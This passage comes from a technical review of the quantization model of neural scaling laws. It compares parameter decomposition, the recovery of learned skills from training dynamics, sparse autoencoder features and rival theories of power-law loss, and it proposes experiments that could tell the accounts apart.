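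In a real network, training has to find the components. The attribution-based method estimates with gradients how much each component matters on each input and pushes the decomposition towards needing few of them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, list four conditions for a good decomposition:

- The components add up to the network's parameters.
- As few of them as possible matter on any one input.
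- Removing any combination of the others leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Storing a thousand components as full lists of parameters would take 67 billion numbers for a network with 67 million parameters. To save memory, later methods split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads from one direction in the layer's input and writes to one direction in its output, like the two components in the example. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so these methods can find more mechanisms than the layer has neurons.

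The methods differ in how they check that subcomponents judged unneeded really are. An intermediate version, stochastic parameter decomposition, removes them at random, wholly or partly. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, used it to recover the two expected steps of an induction head in a toy model. They also found subcomponents for "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2-small, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

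Bushnaq and colleagues replaced random removal with a search for the most damaging removal on each input, because random removal can miss rare but harmful combinations. If the output changes only when ten particular subcomponents are absent and ten others are present, randomly choosing which to keep finds that combination about once in a million tries. They trained the decomposition until even removals chosen to do damage had little effect.

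Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on The Pile. The decomposition had 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. In the attention layers, many subcomponents span several attention heads, and one pair detects "it" followed by a form of "to be". They also rewrote by hand the part of the network that predicts emotions, and the network's behaviour changed as they expected. This is better evidence of a real mechanism than a readable cluster is, because a description that merely sounded right would probably not have let them predict the edit's effect.

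A subcomponent is not a quantum, because it belongs to a single weight matrix, and an induction head needs parts in two layers. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure that groups subcomponents into larger components, but they rarely used it because the subcomponents were already interpretable. This grouping is essential for the quantization model. Without it, the 10,000 subcomponents give only an upper limit on the number of separate mechanisms in the decomposition, and nobody knows how far below that limit the number of quanta lies.

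Parameter decomposition could in principle measure how often skills are used better than QDG does, because one can count how many tokens need each component, including tokens that need several components. But its training objective contains a term that depends on how often subcomponents are used, so the measured frequencies would partly reflect the method.

### Recovering skills from a training run

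Minniti and colleagues, in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, looked for quanta in how a network learns. They trained a three-layer transformer with 29,196 parameters to write numerals out in English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six", using only 300 training numbers of up to six digits.

A prediction event is one output word, or the end of the sequence, for one number. For each event e and each interval t of training, Minniti and colleagues calculated the priority P(e, t), which estimates how much the overall parameter update lowered the loss on that event. It is proportional to the product of the event's own gradient and the gradient averaged over all the training data, and they computed it separately for each layer. They then approximated the priorities by

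P(e, t) ≈ a_1(e) ρ_1(t) + a_2(e) ρ_2(t) + …

where a_q(e) is 1 if event e uses candidate quantum q and 0 otherwise, and ρ_q(t) shows when the network learned q. For example, suppose one candidate has the curve (4, 0, 0) over three intervals and another has (0, 3, 1). An event that uses only the candidate learned early has priorities (4, 0, 0), and an event that uses both has (4, 3, 1). Unlike QDG, this method allows one event to use several quanta.

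They added candidates one at a time and stopped at 13, when the next would have explained less than 3 per cent of the original variation in its layer. They then built a smaller model in which each candidate has a switch and a few output directions, and trained it to imitate the transformer. The smaller model has 35.7 per cent of the transformer's parameters and chooses the same next word 84.7 per cent of the time.

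| Test on 300 new numbers | Transformer | Model built from 13 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct words, given the correct words before them | 93.1% | 86.3% |
| Completely correct number names | 70.3% | 45.7% |

The smaller model loses much more on complete names, because one wrong word makes the whole answer wrong. Its switches partly match recognisable properties. For 346, five candidates are active at "forty", and their descriptions include "the current group of three digits contains hundreds". Six of the 13 candidates matched a simple description well on new data. "Three", "six" and the end of the sequence each depend on several candidates, so even this very simple task is polygenic.

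The experiment also allows a direct check of whether the skills are discrete. The on-or-off candidates explained 45 to 53 per cent of the squared variation in priorities, depending on the layer. A standard decomposition with the same number of terms, which lets events use a term to any degree and lets terms be negative, explained 75 to 79 per cent. Some gap is expected because the standard decomposition is more flexible. But about a fifth of the total priority was negative, meaning that updates made some predictions worse, and the candidates cannot represent negative priorities.

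The number of candidates depends on the stopping rule. Minniti and colleagues obtained 22 when they set it at 1 per cent instead of 3. They divided the same task into 20 quanta when they wrote a program for it by hand. No output direction in the smaller model corresponded to skipping the zeros in numbers such as 3002, and the transformer made its largest errors on such numbers.

The candidates arose in roughly the order the priority formula predicts, with more frequent and simpler ones first. Under all three stopping rules the researchers tried, the rank correlation between learning time and frequency divided by difficulty was between −0.74 and −0.78. But they estimated difficulty from the same training run, so this is a consistency check, not an independent test. They note that the map of connections between candidates is not unique, and that the recovered units would still need to be checked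 for consistency between runs.

Supplying the structure in advance worked better than recovering it. Training a ten-layer transformer to match intermediate results from a model built on the 20-quantum program raised its share of completely correct names from 84.9 to 94.7 per cent, and from 62 to 89 per cent on numbers with internal zeros. This shows that a good division into skills helps a network learn, but not that an ordinary network arrives at the same division unaided.

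### Are features quanta?

Sparse autoencoders have produced by far the longest lists of candidate units, and their features bear some resemblance to quanta. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained autoencoders of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on one of the company's Claude models. Whether a chemical element or a city had its own feature depended on how often the training data mentioned it, and the larger dictionaries included rarer ones. This looks like QH2, with common items first and rare ones later.

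But this order is a property of the autoencoders, since all three dictionaries described the same language model. The result shows that an autoencoder with limited room uses it for common concepts. Testing QH2 would require finding features in language models of different sizes and checking whether the larger models have the smaller models' features plus rarer ones.

Features and quanta also differ in kind. A feature represents something present in the activations, such as "this noun is plural", whereas a quantum is a computation that lowers the loss. The difference may be smaller than it seems, though. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proves that a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input, is a kind of parameter decomposition. The direction that detects a feature in the input corresponds to a subcomponent's reading direction, and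 the direction the feature adds to the output to the subcomponent's writing direction. Researchers who look for features and those who decompose parameters are therefore partly looking for the same objects.

Feature splitting is a more serious obstacle. When a dictionary grows, a feature for a broad concept often splits into several for narrower cases, so the number of features depends on the dictionary as well as the model. Splitting every feature into two equally common halves would leave the slope of the rank-frequency curve unchanged. But if common features split into more pieces than rare ones, the top of the curve becomes flatter, and the exponent measured there depends little on the data. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting in their parameter decomposition than in transcoders. They expected this because their method requires that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination.

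Some skills may not divide into separate features. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which is essentially the skill in the line-length cluster. The model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve in activation space. Each of the autoencoder's features is active over a range of counts, and these ranges overlap. A larger dictionary could cover the same curve with more features, each active over a shorter range, but none of them would be a skill of its own.

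The model also has to find the width of the earlier lines, estimate how much room is left and compare it with the length of the next word. If lines have 80 characters and the current one has 74, "because" does not fit after a space, but "then" does. So the line-length cluster is one behaviour to the reader, but it corresponds to many features in an autoencoder and several linked computations in the network. Indivisible quanta can exist at no more than one of these levels, and we cannot tell which from the cluster alone. A count along a curve can also become gradually more precise as a model improves, which fits poorly with a skill that is either present or absent.

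### What rare skills would cost

Michaud and colleagues write that if their hypothesis is correct, understanding a network "reduces to enumerating its quanta". One could then translate each quantum into something like computer code, study it and eventually run the code in place of the network. Michaud said in the interview that he hoped to find a circuit for each cluster of behaviour.

The power law puts this list in order, but it also makes the list very long. Suppose a network has learned a million quanta at the Pythia exponent, all with the same gain. The first 1,000 account for about two thirds of the total reduction in loss, but reaching 90 per cent takes about 83,000 quanta and 99 per cent takes about 760,000. At one hour of expert work per quantum and 2,000 working hours a year, 90 per cent would take roughly 40 years and 99 per cent roughly 380. The list would be much shorter at α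 = 0.4, so the amount of work depends on the exponent, which QDG couldn't measure.

Rare quanta are also harder to find. In this example, the model uses the millionth quantum on about one token in 40 million. Collecting 25 examples of it, the size of an average cluster in the original experiment, would take a billion tokens. QDG compares every pair of tokens, so for a billion tokens it would need about ten billion times as many comparisons as it did for 10,000. Any practical search would have to be automatic and avoid comparing every pair.

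Stopping after the common skills would still explain most of the average loss, but that loss reflects how often a skill is useful, not how much it matters to people. In the interview, Michaud said he wants to understand networks partly to learn how a model reasons about things such as deception. The quantization model gives no reason to expect a skill of that kind to be among the most often used.

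## Where the power law would come from, and rival explanations

The quantization model derives the power law in the loss by assuming that the frequencies with which skills are used also follow a power law. One objection is that this leaves the power law in the frequencies unexplained. The cluster sizes that Michaud and colleagues found in Pythia were also too imprecise to confirm the assumption. Researchers have since tried to explain the frequencies using the geometry of data, the rules of board games and the statistics of words. Others have derived power laws in the loss without assuming a list of skills.

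### Clusters near a threshold

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) starts with a grid of possible inputs, with one axis for each way inputs can vary independently. Neighbouring points sometimes require the same behaviour, as two slightly different requests for a sonnet do. Brill links two neighbours if one function gives the right answer for both, and counts each cluster of linked points as one quantum. Brill also assumes that a general-purpose learner receives its inputs in a form unrelated to the structure of the task, so each pair of neighbours is linked at random with probability p.

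Percolation theory, a branch of mathematics that physicists and geologists also use, describes such random links. At a critical probability p_c, a cluster appears that extends across the whole grid. The number of ordinary clusters of size s is roughly proportional to

s^(−τ) e^(−as),

where a is zero at p_c and grows as p moves away from it. At p_c the cluster sizes follow a pure power law, and elsewhere the exponential factor removes the largest ones. In a grid with six or more dimensions, τ is 5/2 and a is proportional to (p − p_c)². Coming ten times closer to the threshold therefore extends the power law to clusters a hundred times as large.

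At or just below p_c, the data consist of many separate clusters with power-law sizes, and Brill derives α = 1. The loss should then fall as N^(−1) with model size N and as D^(−1/2) with data size D. Above p_c, one connected cluster dominates, and the learner has to learn a single large function instead of many subtasks.

In Brill's model, a network learns each quantum gradually, by improving its approximation of the function on one cluster. Near the threshold a cluster is four-dimensional, meaning that its size grows as the fourth power of its radius. With n units of capacity, the loss on one cluster falls as n^(−c/4), where c is 2 for a learner that predicts a constant value in each patch and 4 for a ReLU network. If c/4 is well above α, the learner masters each cluster quickly, and the overall loss falls as N^(−α), as in the quantization model. If c/4 is well below α, the learner is still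 improving on the largest clusters, and the overall loss falls as N^(−c/4). ReLU networks are on the borderline, since c/4 and α both equal 1.

The value α = 1 depends on a doubtful step. To rank the clusters, Brill uses the share of grid points in clusters of at least size s, which falls as s^(−1/2). But a cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large as it, and with τ = 5/2 that number falls as s^(−3/2). The k-th largest cluster then has size proportional to k^(−2/3), not k^(−2), which would make α = −1/3. The quantization model gives no power law for negative α.

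Brill's simulations can't settle the matter, because they grow each cluster outwards from a starting point. This samples clusters in proportion to their size, so large ones appear far more often than they do on the grid. Among simulated clusters of at least 300 points, about one in 316 should exceed 30 million points, compared with about one in 32 million on a grid at the threshold. The simulated loss curves matched the predictions well, but the clusters already had the steeper distribution, and the learner was a nearest-neighbour method that knew which cluster each point belonged to, not a neural network.

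Even if the derivation is right, it requires data close to the threshold, and Brill acknowledges that nothing in the model pushes p towards p_c. Brill suggests that people choose to train on data between two extremes, because data far below the threshold look like noise and data far above it depend on too many dimensions at once. This is plausible, but it explains the power law only if people choose data very near the threshold.

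The predictions don't match language models well either. Brill's exponents of 1 and 0.5 are far above the original Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 and 0.28. If capacity grows with a network's width instead of its parameter count, the predicted parameter exponent drops to 0.39. Brill leaves open which assumption is right.

### Positions in board games

In board games, researchers can count the items directly. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents of many sizes with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself, and counted how often each board position occurred. In Connect Four and Pentago, a position's frequency fell with its frequency rank as a power law, with an exponent between about 0.8 and 1.0.

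Earlier studies had found similar laws in the openings of human chess and Go players. AlphaZero learns without human games, so human taste can't be the cause. Neumann and Gros attribute the law to the way the game branches. Suppose every position allows seven moves, players choose at random, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. The starting position appears in every game, any given position after one move appears in one game in 7, and any given position after two moves appears in one game in 49. The seven positions after one move take ranks 2 to 8, and the next 49 take ranks 9 to 57. The frequency at rank k therefore falls in steps, but it stays between about 0.17/k and 1.2/k. When Neumann and Gros simulated random play under the real rules, the steps merged into a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes.

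The measured exponent corresponds to an α between −0.2 and 0, but the quantization model requires a positive α. The measured and required values are hard to compare, because the scaling law for these agents describes playing strength, not loss. Neumann and Gros also use positions as a stand-in for skills, since nobody knows which skills the agents learn.

Neumann and Gros tested the link between frequencies and scaling by changing the temperature, which controls how randomly an agent chooses its moves. At a low temperature an agent repeats its favourite games, and the tail of the frequency curve becomes steeper. The exponent relating playing strength to network size changed with the slope of the tail, though not in the linear relation that the quantization model predicts. The quality of the moves stayed constant over this range, so they conclude that the frequencies cause the change in the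 exponent. At the lowest temperatures, however, 75 to 90 per cent of the positions came from the repeated games, outside the tail whose slope they measured. They also changed the temperature only after training, so the test doesn't show that frequencies determine what a network learns.

In Connect Four, the agents' loss in predicting the winner rises with a position's frequency rank, so they know the common positions best. These positions come early in the game and are also the hardest, judging by how much longer a conventional solver needs to evaluate them. Frequency therefore outweighs difficulty here, unlike in the parity tasks, where networks learned an easy single bit long before a shared three-bit parity. But the loss rises smoothly with rank, whereas the basic model predicts a sharp step at a rank proportional to network size. Neumann and Gros suspect that positions are not independent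 quanta.

### When larger agents play worse

In two other games, Checkers and Oware, playing strength grows with network size up to a point and then falls. The strongest of these Oware agents had not reached perfect play, because agents trained with different settings became stronger.

Both games remove pieces from the board, so the number of possible positions grows at first and then shrinks, and many games pass through the same few endings. End-game positions are therefore among the most frequent. In Oware, roughly the 100 most common positions include no end-game positions, but just past that rank their share jumps to more than 80 per cent, and the frequency curve has a bump at the same rank.

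At that point the loss of the smaller Oware networks jumps by up to a factor of ten. Larger networks predict end-game positions better but early positions worse. This is a bad tradeoff, because a simple search can find the right move near the end, while good openings require knowledge. It would explain why the larger agents lose more games.

The quantization model explains only part of this pattern. A larger network has room for the next most frequent items, which in Oware are nearly useless for winning. But in the model, a larger network also keeps everything a smaller one has learned. During training, the largest Oware network improved on early positions and later got worse on them, while it kept improving on late ones. Neumann and Gros suggest that the network forgets only the early positions because their correct values shift as the agent's play changes, whereas the outcome of a late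 position is almost fixed. This remains a hypothesis, because removing late turns from the training data did not prevent the decline. The shifting targets also come from self-play, so the result doesn't carry over directly to language models, whose training text stays the same.

### From word frequencies to a limit on learning

For language, one could take Zipf's law as an established fact and ask whether it forces the loss to follow a power law. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, gives a chain of proofs. In the notation used here, the steps are:

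1. Zipf's law: the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)).
2. Heaps' law: the number of different items among the first t tokens grows as t^(1/(α+1)).
3. Hilberg's hypothesis: the entropy of t tokens, which measures their information content, is a fixed rate times t plus an extra term that grows as t^(1/(α+1)).
4. Neural scaling: after training on t tokens, the loss stays above its floor by at least a constant times t^(−α/(α+1)).

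At α = 0.25, for example, ten times as much text contains about 6.3 times as many different items.

Each step needs its own assumptions. The lower limit on vocabulary growth requires that an item's appearance not make its return too likely. Independent draws satisfy this condition, but words in real text come in bursts, and Dębowski allows for a weaker condition, which gives a weaker result.

The step to Hilberg's hypothesis also requires every token to consist of a reference to an item and a piece of information about that item, which must stay the same at every mention and not be fully predictable from the other pieces. Hutter's model uses essentially this kind of data, since each feature has a fixed label. Zipf's law alone wouldn't be enough. A text of words drawn independently with Zipfian frequencies has no extra entropy term, because the earlier words don't help to predict the later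 ones.

The last step is the most general because it starts from the entropy and assumes nothing about discrete items. It does assume that a model contains no more information than its parameters allow and extracts no more from the training text than its computation allows. Dębowski considers the second assumption more fragile. The loss in the theorem is also the expected loss on the worst stretch of later text, not on an average one.

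Dębowski's theorem limits the data exponent to at most α/(α+1) and the parameter exponent to at most α, and the quantization model predicts exactly these values. Compression experiments on billion-token corpora suggest that the extra entropy grows as about t^0.8, which corresponds to α = 0.25 and limits of 0.20 for data and 0.25 for parameters. The exponents that Kaplan and colleagues measured without a loss floor are below these limits. The Chinchilla exponents are above them, so either the estimate of 0.8 is off or an assumption fails. One possible problem is the parameter count, which Dębowski calls an imperfect proxy for the information a model holds.

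This account does not explain Zipf's law. Proposed causes include random typing, a tendency for common words to become more common, and links with meaning. Dębowski notes that there is no single accepted explanation. A cause that holds for words would not necessarily apply to skills such as addition, which use many different words.

### Approximation, eigenmodes and interference

Several theories derive the scaling laws without separate skills. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that a network approximates a smooth function on a manifold, a lower-dimensional surface within the space of inputs on which the data lie. A ReLU network fits the function with many small flat pieces. On a surface of dimension d, N pieces have a width of about N^(−1/d). The error of a flat piece is proportional to the square of its width, and squaring the error once more for the loss gives

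L − L∞ ∝ N^(−4/d).

The parameter exponent then depends on the dimension of the data, and the theory does not need to assume that anything already follows a power law. An exponent of 0.34 implies about 12 dimensions, and the Pythia exponent of 0.083 implies about 48. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Pythia losses with a floor, the exponent nearly doubled, which would nearly halve the number of dimensions. Under this theory, every prediction improves a little as the network grows, so a jump in a single ability needs a separate explanation. Barkeshli and colleagues also object that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold. Brill's model includes this theory as the case above the threshold.

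In kernel theories, as in the quantization model, some parts of a task are learned before others. A kernel method predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples, and very wide networks can behave like one if training hardly changes their internal features. The function to be learned is a sum of fixed patterns called eigenmodes, each with an eigenvalue that sets how easily the method learns it. Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan calculated in 2020 how the error on each mode falls with the number of training examples. If the eigenvalues follow a power law, the total error can too.

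Eigenmodes differ from quanta in that a kernel method learns them gradually. In 2021, James Simon and colleagues showed that each mode has a learnability between 0 and 1, and that these values add up to at most the number of training samples. A mode in the middle of the list is typically half learned. Each mode is also spread over many inputs, so a single prediction uses many of them. The solvable model with one number per skill is similar, since every skill improves from the first step. Kernel theories also need a power law in the data, so they face the same objection as the quantization model, but researchers can compute eigenvalues for a given kernel and dataset. The weakness of kernel theories is that they assume fixed internal features, while language models change theirs during training.

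In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a 2026 summary of three papers, Yizhou Liu traces the exponents to the architecture. The width m of a transformer is the number of entries in its activations at each token. A model has to represent far more features than that, so the features share directions (superposition) and interfere with one another. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and the part of the loss from this interference falls as 1/m. A second part falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers, because the layers mostly average out each other's errors. A third part falls as one over the cube root of training time, because of how the model turns its output into probabilities.

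A model of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. Doubling both width and depth takes eight times as many parameters and halves the size-related loss, which gives a parameter exponent of 1/3. In a single pass over the data, the exponent for data is also about 1/3. Yizhou Liu fitted roughly 200 of the Chinchilla runs with separate terms for width, depth and data, and found exponents of 0.98, 1.2 and 0.30, where the theory predicts 1, 1 and 0.33.

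None of these exponents depends on how often a feature is used. In these accounts, a small model represents both common and rare features imperfectly, whereas in the quantization model it lacks the rare ones completely. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla runs separately for each network size and found data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, averaging 0.41. This spread is hard to reconcile with a universal exponent of 1/3.

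### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two properties of a text. The first is how quickly a longer context makes the next token more predictable. They assume that the entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls toward a limit and that the remaining gap shrinks as n^(−γ), which is a form of Hilberg's hypothesis. The second is how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. They assume that it falls as n^(−β) for tokens n apart.

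A model can use a token at distance n only if the training data reveal the correlation at that distance. With D training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is of order D^(−1/2). The model can therefore look back as far as the distance n* at which

n*^(−β) ∝ D^(−1/2), so n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).

Putting this distance into the formula for the entropy gives

L − L∞ ∝ n*^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)),

and so α_D = γ/(2β). If β were 1, a hundred times as much data would let the model look back ten times as far.

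Cagnetta and colleagues found γ = 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-style transformers on both, and the measured learning curves followed the predicted slopes closely, especially with long contexts. They fitted no constant to those curves, so this is a much stricter test than a fit with an adjustable exponent. But the prediction depends on neural networks. Nobody can count every possible context, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models, though three architectures gave consistent values.

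The formula holds only if the model quickly learns to use the tokens within its reach, so that the limit on distance dominates the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. The theory also covers only the data exponent, so it can't replace the quantization model's account of scaling with network size. But it shows that one can predict the data exponent of a real language model without knowing its skills. Making the same prediction with the quantization model would require an independent measurement of α.

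### Power-law loss without power-law data

The random walks that Barkeshli and colleagues used need not contain any power law. Their simplest dataset uses a graph of 8,192 nodes in which every pair has the same chance of a link. Each node has about 13 neighbours, and the walker moves to one of them at random, so a network has to learn which nodes can follow which. All nodes appear about equally often, and so do the transitions from each node.

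The loss of two-layer transformers still fell toward a floor as a power law, with exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The squared error of the power-law fit was 7 times smaller than that of an exponential fit for parameters and 24 times smaller for data. A smaller graph of about 1,000 nodes gave exponents of 0.67 and 0.68. Graphs whose links do follow a power law, with a few very well connected nodes, gave similar results but a slightly worse fit for parameters.

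Learning a table of probabilities produces a power law by itself. A program that counts how often each node follows each other node has an excess loss that falls as 1/D, because its estimates become more accurate as the sample size D grows. The loss on language may include this term too, but the term could shrink too fast to matter next to the loss from unlearned rare skills, as happened in Hutter's model with unreliable labels. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the exponents for language depend on word or skill frequencies.

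Barkeshli and colleagues then moved step by step towards natural language. They trained two-layer transformers on text from a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous one, and on text generated by small transformers. The last column gives α_N/(α_N + 1), the data exponent that the quantization model predicts from the parameter exponent α_N.

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Predicted data exponent |
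|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Bigram text | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Natural text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | 0.33 |

The data exponent is above the prediction in every row. The parameter exponent falls by half as the text becomes more complex, while the data exponent stays near 0.5 for all four kinds of text. In the quantization model, both exponents depend on the same α, so they should fall together. Versions in which rare skills take up more parameters could produce this pattern, but they have more adjustable constants.

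The parameter exponent also depends on the network. It was 0.35 instead of about 0.5 on the same kind of text with a more common way of scaling the initial weights and learning rates, longer contexts, and larger batches. A theory that derives the exponent from the data alone cannot explain that difference.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

These theories all predict nearly the same average loss curve, so that curve can't show which one is right. They make different predictions about individual skills and about the effect of changing the data.

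| Account | What would change the exponent | A rare skill in a small network |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | Different use frequencies | Absent |
| Function on a manifold | A different data dimension | Present but imprecise |
| Kernel eigenmodes | Different eigenvalues | Partly learned |
| Superposition | A different architecture | Present but blurred by other features |
| Token statistics | Different correlations or entropies over distance | No prediction |

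Yizhou Liu argues that the number of steps and the quality of the text limit training, so more passes over a large, varied dataset could replace new text. The threshold argument and the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues both require more distinct text. In the runs by Xu and colleagues, more distinct text lowered the loss considerably even with the best number of passes. This favours theories in which the amount of distinct data matters, at least for small corpora. The runs used 100 to 400 million tokens, which may be too few to test Yizhou Liu's claim about datasets that are already large and diverse.

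Another test is to vary a network's shape. If each quantum takes a fixed number of parameters, the loss should depend on the total number of parameters, not on the ratio of width to depth. Yizhou Liu's formula instead predicts a best ratio of about 70 for large networks. Ratios between 30 and 180 would raise the reducible loss by less than 5 per cent, while a ratio of 700 would raise the size-related part of the loss by about 86 per cent. Extreme shapes may also be harder to train, so the more useful evidence would be whether the loss follows the predicted curve at intermediate ratios.

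Researchers could test the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues by cutting a corpus into short blocks and shuffling them. This would keep word frequencies the same but remove correlations beyond the length of a block. The theory predicts that the loss stops improving with more data once the model can look back over a whole block. The quantization model gives no reason to expect a limit at that distance unless many skills need a longer context. Researchers could check whether they do by comparing the loss on tokens early and late in each block.

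The most direct test of the quantization model is a variant of the planted-skill experiment suggested earlier for measuring τ. Researchers would plant skills whose frequencies follow a power law with a chosen α, train language models of many sizes, and measure the loss on the planted tokens alone. If the quantization model is right, that loss should fall with exponent α, and changing α should change the slope, as it does for networks trained on parity problems. If superposition is the explanation, the slope should stay near 1/3 whatever the frequencies, and small models should show a faint trace of every planted skill, even the rarest.
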